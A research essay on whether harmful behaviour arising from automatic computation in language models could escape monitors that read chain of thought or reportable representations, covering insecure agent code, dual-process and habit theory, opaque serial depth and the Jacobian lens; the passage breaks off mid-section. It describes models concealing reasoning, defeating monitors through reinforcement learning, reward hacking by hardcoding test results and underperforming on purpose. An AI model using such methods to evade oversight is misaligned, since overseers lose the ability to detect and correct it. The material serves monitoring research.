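# Harmful behaviour from automatic processing in language models, and why monitors of deliberation can miss it

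## What monitors of deliberation read and what they leave out

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, which read files, execute commands and change software with limited human review, and they use monitors to catch harmful behaviour. Some monitors read only the model's deliberation, which is either its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before or between its answers and actions) or internal representations that it could put into words if asked. Much of a model's computation depends on neither. Researchers therefore ask whether this automatic computation could produce harmful behaviour without leaving any sign of it in the deliberation that these monitors read.

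Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a login page to a web service. The agent writes working code that signs session tokens, the strings that prove a user has logged in, with a secret key typed directly into the source file. Anyone who can read the file can forge a login. The chain of thought covers the web framework, the required response codes and a failing test. It contains no plan to weaken the service and no mention of the key, so a monitor that searches the text for bad intent finds nothing to flag.

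The example is hypothetical, but flaws like it are common. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) catalogues cases in which agents' code passed its checks but failed the task's security purpose. In 41 of them (24.1%), the agent introduced a vulnerability absent from the original input, and in ten it wrote a signing key, password or similar secret into the code. These failures do not require an attacker. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Iha et al., 2026) attributes insecure defaults to an objective that rewards code for running and for meeting the literal request, while developers usually leave their security requirements unstated.

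When a language model writes insecure code, its reasoning often does not mention security. *SecReason* (2026) describes a search of such reasoning for the word stems "secur" and "vulnerab". At least one stem appeared in 16.7% to 66.7% of the texts behind insecure programs on the CWEval benchmark, and in 23.1% to 54.5% on SecCodeBench. A keyword count somewhat understates how often models discussed security, since a model can describe a flaw in other words. Among programs whose reasoning did mention security, 5.4% to 61.1% still failed a security test.

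*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) traced some of these flaws to imitation. The researchers gave agents identical tasks in two versions of a code base, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. Across 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects, the share of secure implementations was on average 35.4% lower in the insecure version. The drop was only 3.4% when agents built a new web application beside insecure ones that the task did not need. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. The agents pointed to similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases when asked why they had written it that way.

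So the models usually knew enough to recognise the flaw but did not use that knowledge while writing the code. This fits the idea that they were following a routine, though an explanation collected afterwards is weak evidence of what produced the code. Such an explanation also cannot show whether the copying bypassed all of the model's deliberation or only the written part, which depends on how the network computes.

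### Forward passes and written reasoning

Current language models are almost all transformers. A transformer represents each token of its input as a vector, a long list of numbers, and processes the vectors through a stack of layers. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it produces one new token. At every token position the network maintains a running vector called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. In simplified form,

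$$h_{\ell+1,t} = h_{\ell,t} + F_\ell(h_{\ell,1}, \ldots, h_{\ell,t})$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $F_\ell$ is whatever the layer computes. The layer can draw on earlier positions because of attention, a mechanism that fetches information from any preceding point in the text.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vector changes from layer to layer. At the first layer it encodes little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix directly gives the network's prediction, as a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software uses these scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

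The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a model can compute in a single pass, but the model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it can write "21", read that token back as input on the next pass, write "42", and continue to 49. Chain of thought lets a model work in this way on problems that need far more steps than the network has layers. However, each pass adds only one token to the text, while the residual stream holds a large vector at every layer, and attention gives later passes access to vectors from earlier positions. The text is therefore an incomplete record of the information that later passes receive from earlier ones, even when every sentence in it is true.

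### The evidence a monitor can use

The monitor is often another AI model. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors during training, evaluation and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement as one frontier agent reviewing another's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that the monitor may see the actions, the reasoning or both, and is meant to block an action before it does harm.

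How well monitoring works depends on the monitored system as well as the monitor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence what it is doing and whether it functions as intended.

Actions and outputs are the most direct of these. The login code itself contains the exposed key, and a reviewer who looks for exposed keys will find it however the model came to write it. But the reviewer has to know what to look for. Iha et al. point out that automated code scanners detect only known patterns and depend on rules that experts must maintain. A command to delete a file may be sabotage or housekeeping, and a reviewer can rarely tell which from the command alone.

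Chain of thought can show the purpose behind a model's actions. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that, in practical settings, monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform monitors that see only actions, and that longer chains are typically easier to monitor. It also finds frontier models "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other institutions, recommends investing in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safeguards, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

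A monitor can also read activations, the vectors inside the network. The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. It shows only what the model could report, so a monitor built on it is still a deliberation monitor. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that detects one property, such as deception, from activations. A probe can in principle respond to any pattern that its training examples share, including patterns the model couldn't report.

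Gurnee and colleagues found that the part of an activation the lens can express never accounts for more than about a tenth of its variation. The lens therefore misses most of the network's activity, although the size of that activity is a poor guide to its influence on behaviour.

### Automatic and deliberate processing

The contrast between automatic and deliberate processing comes from psychology. Dual-process theories distinguish a fast, associative mode of thought from a slow, effortful, rule-based one. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularised the names System 1 and System 2 for these modes. Recognising a face is a standard example of System 1, and working through an unfamiliar problem is one of System 2. In an influential version of the theory, System 1 supplies a default answer, and System 2 checks it and sometimes overrides it. Practice can make a task more automatic,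 so that a driver who once had to attend to every gear change can later change gear while talking.

Psychologists disagree about whether two systems exist. Magda Osman argued in a 2004 review that a single system, reasoning with representations that vary by degree, accounts for the same experimental results. *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) summarises further doubts. People often sense a logical conflict intuitively, which is hard to explain if a slow system has to take over before they can check the logic. Neuroscientists have not found distinct patterns of brain activity for the two modes. Some theorists would replace the word "system" with "clusters of characteristics".

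Writers on AI apply the labels inconsistently as well. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls large language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they generate text step by step and can reason in writing. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) discusses proposals to add an explicit System 2 module to such models, which imply that the models lack one. Roitman's label describes the model as a whole, but even a model that writes pages of careful reasoning produces each word in a forward pass, parts of which may run automatically.

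Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, offers a mechanism for this contrast. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace, from which the other processors can read it. Contents compete for the limited space, and well-practised operations can run in dedicated circuits without entering the workspace. The theory guided the experiments of Gurnee and colleagues, who found a small set of reportable representations with a similar function in Anthropic's Claude models. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, responded with a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains one limit of the analogy: recurrent loops sustain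 the brain's workspace over time, whereas the model's develops across the layers of a single pass. Gurnee and colleagues also found no clearly separate processors in the models, and they take no position on whether the models have experiences.

Experiments by Gurnee and colleagues offer a definition that avoids the dispute over systems. From here on, a computation is automatic if its result does not change when researchers swap or remove the relevant reportable representations. In one test, the researchers replaced a model's representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it worked on a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Continuing the passage was therefore automatic with respect to that representation, while naming the language was not.

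The definition does not include speed, effort or awareness, and the researchers say it matches human automaticity only in part. It also lets automaticity vary by degree, as Osman's account would suggest, because a swap can change a result often, rarely or never.

"Spanish" appeared in the lens readings during both tasks, although only one task depended on it, so an automatic computation can leave visible traces that play no part in the result. The test also depends on the method used to locate reportable representations. The standard lens names only concepts that correspond to a single token, so a computation that depends on some other reportable concept could be mistaken for an automatic one.

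### Four kinds of failure

A deliberation monitor can fail because the model conceals its reasoning, people cannot read the reasoning, the model reasons without writing it out, or the behaviour is automatic. Reading the network's internal representations may help with some of these failures but not others, so they need different remedies.

| Failure | What the chain of thought contains | What reportable representations may contain |
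|---|---|---|
| Concealment | An incomplete or misleading account | The hidden plan |
| Unreadable reasoning | The reasoning, in a form people cannot follow | The reasoning, where ordinary words exist for its concepts |
| Silent reasoning | Little or nothing of the reasoning | The intermediate steps |
| Automatic computation | Nothing about the behaviour's cause | Nothing, or related words with no causal role |

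The most familiar worry is that models will conceal misbehaviour from these monitors. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier work at OpenAI in which developers penalised "bad thoughts" during training. The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and went on misbehaving. Concealment requires some control over what the reasoning text contains, and that control is growing. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had told the models to leave the content out, so its results do not show how often they would do so unprompted.

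A model's reasoning can be unreadable without any intent to hide it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) divides unreadable reasoning into new languages or dialects, information hidden in subtle choices of wording, and concepts alien to human thought. OpenAI's o3 model is a partial precedent for the first, as its reasoning used unusual terms in non-standard ways. Liu and colleagues deliberately created an example by training a model on reasoning in which a fixed codebook replaced the numerals and key terms but preserved the logic. Models could also use latent reasoning, passing vectors from step to step instead of writing text. *Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 AISI report that drew on expert opinion, records disagreement over whether such designs will become dominant and how far models will come to use non-human concepts.

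A model can reason inside the network without writing out the steps, even when it is able to write them. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens readings at successively later layers. Models can now solve far harder problems this way. AISI tested models on mathematics without written working, and 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models solved without written working would take such a student about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, not of how long the model took.

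OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) treats this ability, which it calls no-CoT capability, and a model's control over its written reasoning as two imperfect proxies for monitorability. No-CoT capability rises as base models get better at predicting text and with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, can increase a model's control over the text. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chain of thought. Reading a model's internal activity may still recover silent reasoning, as in the arithmetic example, so this trend is mainly a problem for monitors that read text.

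Both kinds of deliberation monitor could miss harmful behaviour that comes from automatic computation. In the login example, the surrounding code might lead the model to expose the key as directly as Spanish text leads it to continue in Spanish. The model would then have no thought about the key to write down, and its choice would not depend on any reportable representation. The reasoning text could describe the model's deliberation accurately and completely and still omit the cause of the flaw.

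Tests on text alone cannot separate this case from silent reasoning. Liu and colleagues propose a score, which they call necessity, for how far an answer depends on the written reasoning:

$$\mathrm{Nec} = \frac{\log p_{\text{orig}} - \log p_{\text{nec}}}{-(\log p_{\text{orig}} + \log p_{\text{nec}})}$$

Here $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the probability that the model gives its answer after its chain of thought, and $p_{\text{nec}}$ is the probability that it gives the same answer when instructed to write no reasoning. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the score is about 0.96. If it stays at 0.9, the score is zero and the chain of thought was unnecessary.

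Liu and colleagues use the score to detect post-hoc rationalisation, in which a model settles on an answer before or early in its reasoning and then writes a justification for it. But the score would be near zero whether the model settled on the answer by reasoning silently or by computing it automatically. Telling the two apart requires intervening on the activations.

### The weak and strong forms of the hypothesis

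The weak form of the hypothesis holds that automatic computation produces some harmful outputs without any bad intent. One well-controlled demonstration would establish it. The exposed key would qualify if researchers could remove the model's reportable representations of secrets, keys and attackers and found that the model still wrote the same line of code. Evidence that models write insecure code without discussing security makes the weak form plausible but does not test it, because none of the coding studies above reports such an intervention.

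The strong form of the claim is that serious misbehaviour, such as sabotaging a project or copying data out of a secure system, can become automatic with enough practice, which for a language model means repeated reinforcement during training. Gurnee and colleagues give this possibility as a reason not to rely on the Jacobian lens alone. They suggest that a misaligned behaviour might bypass the reportable representations once training has reinforced it into a fixed circuit. They infer this from harmless, well-practised tasks such as continuing a passage.

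The inference is uncertain because the harmless tasks may be a poor model for sabotage. Copying an insecure pattern takes little more than predicting text from its context, whereas sabotage usually has to fit a particular project, its safeguards, and events that never appeared in exactly the same form in training. In the same experiments, tasks tended to depend on reportable representations when the model had to pass an intermediate result to whichever operation the context called for. The strong form of the claim therefore depends on how much of a serious offence a model could carry out without this flexibility.

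## Theory: which harmful acts need deliberation and which can become habits

The case for trusting deliberation monitors is that a transformer can compute only a limited number of sequential steps in one forward pass. If a harmful plan needs more steps than that, some of it must appear where a monitor can read it. But many harmful acts need only a few steps, and practice might let a model perform them without deliberating.

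### Why long plans have to be written down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* compares the chain of thought to a person's working memory. Attention cannot replace the chain of thought in this role, because it carries information from earlier tokens to later ones only towards higher layers. A result from the top of the network can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token.

The paper distinguishes this necessity from propensity, a model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Propensity also helps monitors, but it can disappear, for instance if developers penalise long reasoning or a model learns that someone is reading. Necessity is a firmer basis for monitoring, but it guarantees only that the text contains some information the model uses. People may not understand that information, and the text may omit the incriminating part of the reasoning.

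Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on the limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations between one readable point, such as a written token, and the next. Each operation combines at most two numbers. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then combine the results. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the depth for a text of $T$ tokens is at most

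$$D(T) = 11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

The limit for one pass is 11,662 operations at the model's maximum text length. Many of these are additions inside a single layer, so a pass contains far fewer than 11,662 steps of reasoning. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations, but each token the model writes allows another full pass, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning raise the total limit roughly a thousandfold.

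Complexity theory gives some reason to think that this limit applies to planning. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits of very low depth and reasonable size cannot solve a standard class of planning problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass. However, the theorem describes how difficulty grows with problem size, so we cannot use it to determine whether a particular model can work out a particular plan in one pass.

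*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that depth closely follows the number of layers in open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Over a shorter period, the problems that models can solve without written working have become much harder. This suggests that models are getting more out of roughly the same depth, so their silent ability can grow even if depth does not.

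A different architecture could remove the limit. With latent reasoning, a model's opaque depth would grow in proportion to the number of steps it took. Opaque depth also depends on which intermediate states count as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma, for example, produces many tokens in parallel and refines them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque depth at up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people cannot interpret what passes between rounds, and at 1.1 times if they can.

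*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiments on necessity. They used tasks that a model could do well only by reasoning in writing, and tested whether it could evade a monitor and still succeed. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitorability measured in these experiments as perfect or nearly perfect.

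*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* reports that models evaded monitoring more easily as researchers gave them more help. The researchers explained the monitoring to the models, suggested ways to hide reasoning and provided scratch space that the monitor could not see. They also used an automated search for evasion strategies and, finally, reinforcement learning against the monitor. Specific suggestions had intermediate success, the automated search found better strategies than people had written, and enough reinforcement learning defeated the monitor completely. These experiments measured how well models can hide reasoning that they need, so they do not show what happens when a harmful act needs no reasoning.

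The roadmap turns the necessity argument into a two-part safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers would first show that the model cannot cause one without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would catch any dangerous reasoning in it. The first part is hard to test. A model barred from using its reasoning section can reason in its answer instead, which leads testers to overestimate what it can do without reasoning. Tests can also underestimate this ability, because some models do better with extra tokens, even meaningless filler, and a model might underperform on purpose.

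### Harmful acts that need few steps

According to the roadmap, its safety case does not cover every route to catastrophe. If a model could cause a catastrophe without any reasoning that a monitor can read, developers would need a separate argument for that route.

The necessity argument covers fewer cases than it may seem to, because a task can require long reasoning while the harmful part of it does not. Bürger and colleagues give a hypothetical example of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its developers measure success. The model needs its chain of thought to work out what a difficult programming task requires and that it cannot solve the task honestly. It then cheats by writing the expected test results directly into the program, which takes no further planning. The necessity argument would apply to the cheating only if the cheat were complicated enough to need many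 consecutive forward passes of its own. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable for cheats that complicated, provided the model has not learned to control or garble its reasoning text.

Applied to four examples, the test gives the following results. The last column is a theoretical judgement, not an experimental finding.

| Harmful act | Serial computation needed | What the text has to contain | Could it become a habit? |
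|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step intrusion into a network | Long, since each step depends on what earlier ones revealed | Intermediate results, in the reasoning or in commands and their output | Single steps could; a whole intrusion only if targets are very similar |
| Biased yes-or-no decision | Short, even if the rest of the case needs long reasoning | Nothing about the bias | Yes |
| Unsafe default in code | Short, since nearby code can suggest the line | Nothing about the flaw | Yes |
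| Approval of a harmful request | Short if the model does not check the request | Nothing about the harm | Yes, after many similar approvals |

The intrusion is the strongest case for monitoring, but even there the plan doesn't have to appear in the reasoning. The model also reads back its own commands and the computer's replies. A scan might reveal an open port, which might prompt a familiar command, and its output might prompt another. Each response could be automatic while the record of commands and replies tracks progress. A monitor that reads only the reasoning could miss such a sequence, though one that also reads the commands would have plenty of evidence.

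Bias can also enter through long reasoning that the model needs. Bürger and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses using patient records. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning, and compared its answers with and without individual facts. Where they needed precise estimates, they sampled at least 1,000 chains of thought. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a record entry called "query on thyroxine", which refers to a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. In its reasoning, the model almost never cited either as a factor.

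The researchers then tested whether the model had added these facts only at the end. They generated reasoning without the fact, then inserted the fact once the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have acted while the model was reasoning. The experiment shows that reasoning can be necessary for an answer and still omit a fact that influenced the reasoning. It does not show that the influence was automatic in the sense used here, because the researchers did not intervene on reportable representations. They also tested only harmless tasks and models with up to 31 billion parameters.

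A monitor that reads those representations might catch some of what the text leaves out. However, the necessity argument gives no extra reason to expect this. A model's fixed depth forces it to do long computations in text, but the architecture doesn't require short computations to pass through representations that the model could put into words.

### How practice makes behaviour automatic

A computation can be short without being automatic. Whether people learn to perform a demanding task without effort depends heavily on how consistent their practice is. *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977) describes experiments in which participants memorised up to four characters and then looked for them in 20 rapid displays. In consistent practice, a target character never appeared as a distractor, whereas in varied practice characters switched between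 the two roles from trial to trial. Participants with varied practice did much worse when they had more characters to compare. For those with consistent practice, the number hardly mattered, which suggests that they no longer compared the characters one by one.

A further experiment followed four people as they learned to detect nine consonants among nine others. Over 1,500 trials, the share of targets they detected rose from just over 50% to about 90%. They reported rehearsing the letters with effort for roughly the first 600 trials, then gradually stopped noticing any rehearsal. After 2,100 trials, the researchers swapped the targets and distractors and told the participants. The old response still interfered, even though the participants knew the new rule. Detection fell well below its level at the start of training, and the participants needed about 2,100 trials to return to 90%, compared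 with about 900 to reach it the first time.

*Incidental covariation learning leading to strategy change* describes the psychologist Gordon Logan's explanation of how people automate tasks. Each time people solve a problem, they store it in memory with its answer. When the problem comes up again, they both try to recall the answer and calculate it, and they use whichever result comes first. The more copies they have stored, the more likely recall is to finish first. On this account, people automate particular problems, starting with those they practise most, and do not necessarily gain a general skill. A rival view holds that people also have to decide to use a shortcut. In one experiment, some participants could report a useful pattern afterwards although they had never used it to choose their responses.

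Research on animals usually defines a habit differently, as an action that does not depend on the current value of its outcome. Adams and Dickinson pioneered the standard method, the outcome-devaluation test. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe a typical version. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a feeding compartment to get a food pellet. The experimenters make the food less attractive by feeding the rats beforehand or by pairing the food with illness. They then let the rats press the lever without delivering any food, so that the rats learn nothing new about its value during the test. A rat that presses to get the food should press less than rats whose food kept its value, whereas a rat that presses from habit should press about as much as before.

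*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering that moderately trained animals respond to a change in the outcome's value, while heavily trained ones do not. The effect of extra training depends on the task, since rats that had learned two actions that produced two different foods stayed sensitive to the change even after extensive training.

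Daw and colleagues explain the difference with two ways of choosing an action. A planner works through the likely consequences of each option. A habit learner stores, or caches, a single number for each action, based on past rewards. After each trial it updates this value $V$ using the reward $r$ and a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V)$$

Suppose that $V$ starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.1 and an action earns a reward of 1 on each of 50 trials. The cached value rises to $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or about 0.995. The action then stops earning a reward, while an alternative is worth 0.5. A planner whose model includes the change switches at once. The habit learner continues because its stored value is still higher, and each unrewarded trial reduces that value by only a tenth. The value is about 0.529 after six trials and 0.476 after seven, when the habit learner switches.

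More practice would barely change this result, because the value cannot rise above 1, and starting from exactly 1 the switch would still take seven trials. The equation therefore explains why a cached value changes slowly, but not why overtraining produces habits. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain relies on whichever method gives the less uncertain estimate. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so it dominates early in training. But each step of planning adds some error, and with enough practice the cached value becomes more certain for actions several steps from the reward. When there are more actions and outcomes to learn about, the animal has less experience of each, and planning keeps its advantage.

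The evidence that practice creates habits is weaker in people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, participants learned to avoid electric shocks, and repeating the action eight or sixteen times as often had no measurable effect on how flexibly they behaved. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions can be mistaken for habits when an experiment fails to make the outcome less desirable.

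### What carries over to language models

Reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward, but the changed weights, like a cached value, need not record why those outputs earned it. A model rewarded for approving requests could therefore continue to approve them after the reason for doing so had gone. In most deployments the weights also stay fixed, which amounts to a learning rate of zero, so no number of bad outcomes would weaken the tendency until the developer retrained the model. Instructions and earlier results in the model's context could still change what it did.

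Consistent practice probably matters for language models too. In training, a cue such as a failing test may call for the same kind of response thousands of times. Logan's account and the theory of circuit depth both suggest that a network could store responses to situations that recur, but not to every situation a saboteur might meet. A stored answer can replace a long calculation, and in principle a large enough table of answers could replace any calculation, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the size of such a table grows exponentially with the length of the input.

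Other parts of the comparison are only analogy. Researchers have not shown that language models contain separate planning and habit systems that compete for control. Reinforcement learning also usually adjusts a language model's output probabilities directly, without storing a value for each action.

Training can lengthen a model's written reasoning, whereas practice tends to reduce deliberation in people. According to the roadmap, models' scores during reinforcement learning tend to rise together with the length of their reasoning. The reward strengthens both a successful action and the reasoning that led to it, so repeated training might make deliberation more firmly established. However, developers pay for every token and may penalise length. Even a model that writes less could still rely on the same reportable representations. Experiments on models are therefore needed to determine whether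 reinforcement can turn misbehaviour into what Gurnee and colleagues call a fixed circuit.

One such experiment could adapt the devaluation test. Researchers could reward a model for making tests pass, then tell it that the tests are obsolete and only security matters. If it kept writing insecure code to pass them, the behaviour would look like a habit, but the warning from Vázquez-Millán and colleagues would apply, because the model might not have accepted the new goal. This result would also not prove that a deliberation monitor would miss the behaviour, because the model could ignore the new goal and still depend on reportable representations to produce the code.

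### How test scores can mislead

If some harmful acts are automatic, a monitor's score depends heavily on which cases the test contains. Let $f$ be the share of harmful acts that are automatic, and let $R_d$ and $R_a$ be the shares of deliberate and automatic acts that the monitor catches. Its overall detection rate is

$$R = (1 - f)R_d + fR_a$$

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of deliberate harmful acts and no automatic ones, and a fifth of harmful acts are automatic. It then catches 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, of all harmful acts, but would still score 95% on a test with only deliberate cases. A developer relying on that test would expect to miss 50 of every 1,000 harmful acts but would miss 240. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the share of automatic acts in real use.

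Deliberate cases are also the easiest to collect. If researchers find misbehaviour by searching chains of thought for bad intent, they will miss acts that involve no such reasoning. Tests that instruct a model to pursue a hidden goal may have the same weakness, because the instruction gives the model something to deliberate about. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) argues that researchers should measure monitors under conditions like those of deployment, but acknowledges that genuinely harmful behaviour is hard to study directly.

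Reading the same text more carefully cannot solve this problem. In the example, detecting every deliberate act would raise the overall detection rate only to 80%. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes a monitor that misreads the reasoning from reasoning that lacks the necessary information. It reports that training can make models' reasoning more informative, but says that models' growing abilities without written reasoning already cast doubt on the future of this kind of monitoring. Training a model to explain itself more fully might help with causes it can report, but is less likely to help with causes it cannot put into words.

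Using a monitor to improve a model can make the mismatch worse. The roadmap warns that when developers fix the problems a monitor reveals, they select for problems it cannot detect. If they eliminated 95% of the 800 deliberate acts in the example, 40 would remain alongside the 200 automatic ones. The model would do far less harm overall, but five-sixths of the remaining acts would be automatic, and the monitor's results would make the model look almost entirely safe.

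### Whether automatic harm could be catastrophic

Critics of the hypothesis can accept all of this and still doubt that it matters much, because they think automatic acts are too simple to cause a catastrophe. The most severe risks usually involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, as when a model secretly copies its own weights to another computer. According to the roadmap, a model is unlikely to be able to build a biological weapon or escape from a server in a single forward pass. Habits are also poorly suited to such tasks, which rarely recur in the same form.

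This is a good argument against automatic versions of those acts, but a simple act can still do great damage if it happens often enough. Suppose a coding model builds ten million login pages in a year and exposes the signing key in one of every thousand. That would create 10,000 insecure services, and an attacker who learned the pattern could search for all of them. Copies of a model share weights, so they are likely to share the flaw, whereas human programmers make more varied mistakes.

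Repetition also makes this kind of harm easier to find without reading the model's deliberation. A reviewer who checked 5,000 of those login pages at random would have a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one exposed key. But the reviewer would have to recognise the flaw, and a subtle bias in decisions might show up only when someone compared thousands of similar cases.

A simple act can also have a large effect when the model has enough authority. An agent that controls payments, software releases or access to a secure system may only need to write "yes" to make other systems carry out a complicated operation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* acknowledges that "not all dangerous actions will require reasoning to execute", especially as people entrust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks. The remedy is to limit what one approval can do, for example by requiring an independent check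 before a large transfer.

Random checks are much less useful against a single disastrous approval than against a flaw that recurs thousands of times. Even a rare approval of this kind can come from a common habit. An agent could learn to approve requests through thousands of routine cases in which approval was correct, and then approve a dangerous request that looked like the others.

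## Intervention experiments: which tasks run without reportable representations

Researchers test whether a computation is automatic by changing what a model could report and checking whether the result of the computation also changes. Gurnee and colleagues published a large set of such experiments in July 2026. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Changing the reportable representations altered the models' reports and much of their multi-step reasoning, but did not affect some routine tasks, such as continuing a text. How strongly these results support the hypothesis depends on how well the Jacobian lens finds the representations a model can report.

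### How the Jacobian lens reads an activation

Suppose researchers slightly change the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector $h_{L,s}$ at that position and at every later position $s$. If the change is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size, and a matrix of partial derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. The lens uses the average of this matrix:

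$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\; t,\; s \ge t}{\text{average}}\; \frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The average covers the starting positions $t$, the positions $s$ from each of them onwards, and 1,000 passages $p$ of text similar to the model's training data. It gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the network's usual last steps:

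$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Here norm is the network's final rescaling, $W_U$ is the fixed matrix that turns a vector into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The reading is the few tokens with the highest probabilities.

Averaging across texts separates the model's general tendency to mention a concept from how one prompt uses it. For example, if a prompt tells the model to answer "yes" when a city is in France, strengthening the representation of Paris makes "yes" more likely. In most other text, it makes the model more likely to mention Paris, so the link to "yes" almost disappears from the average.

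Each token has its own lens vector, which is a row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains why a small push along this vector raises the token's score more, on average, than a push of the same length in any other direction. In a single context, the effect of a small push on the score is the dot product of the push and the score's gradient. The average effect is therefore the dot product of the push and the average gradient, which is the lens vector.

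The older logit lens skips the Jacobian and applies the network's last steps directly to an intermediate activation. It is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. This assumes that every layer represents concepts in the same way as the final layer. The two lenses agree closely in the final layers, but the logit lens becomes less reliable in earlier layers.

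Another method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from each layer, so it tends to skip to the answer. In a problem with the hidden steps "Mars" and then "red", the Jacobian lens showed both in order, while the tuned lens showed "red" from an early stage. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three methods on six sets of prompts with known hidden steps. The Jacobian lens found the steps most reliably on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two.

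None of the lenses gives meaningful readings in roughly the first third of the network. The researchers do not know whether those layers contain nothing reportable or the lenses fail to read what is there. Readings become informative about 38% of the way through, and in the last few layers they mostly show the next token. Most of the interventions therefore target the layers in between.

### The J-space and the swap

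A model's vocabulary contains more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so many different combinations of lens vectors can produce the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues look for a good approximation that uses only a few vectors, none with a negative weight:

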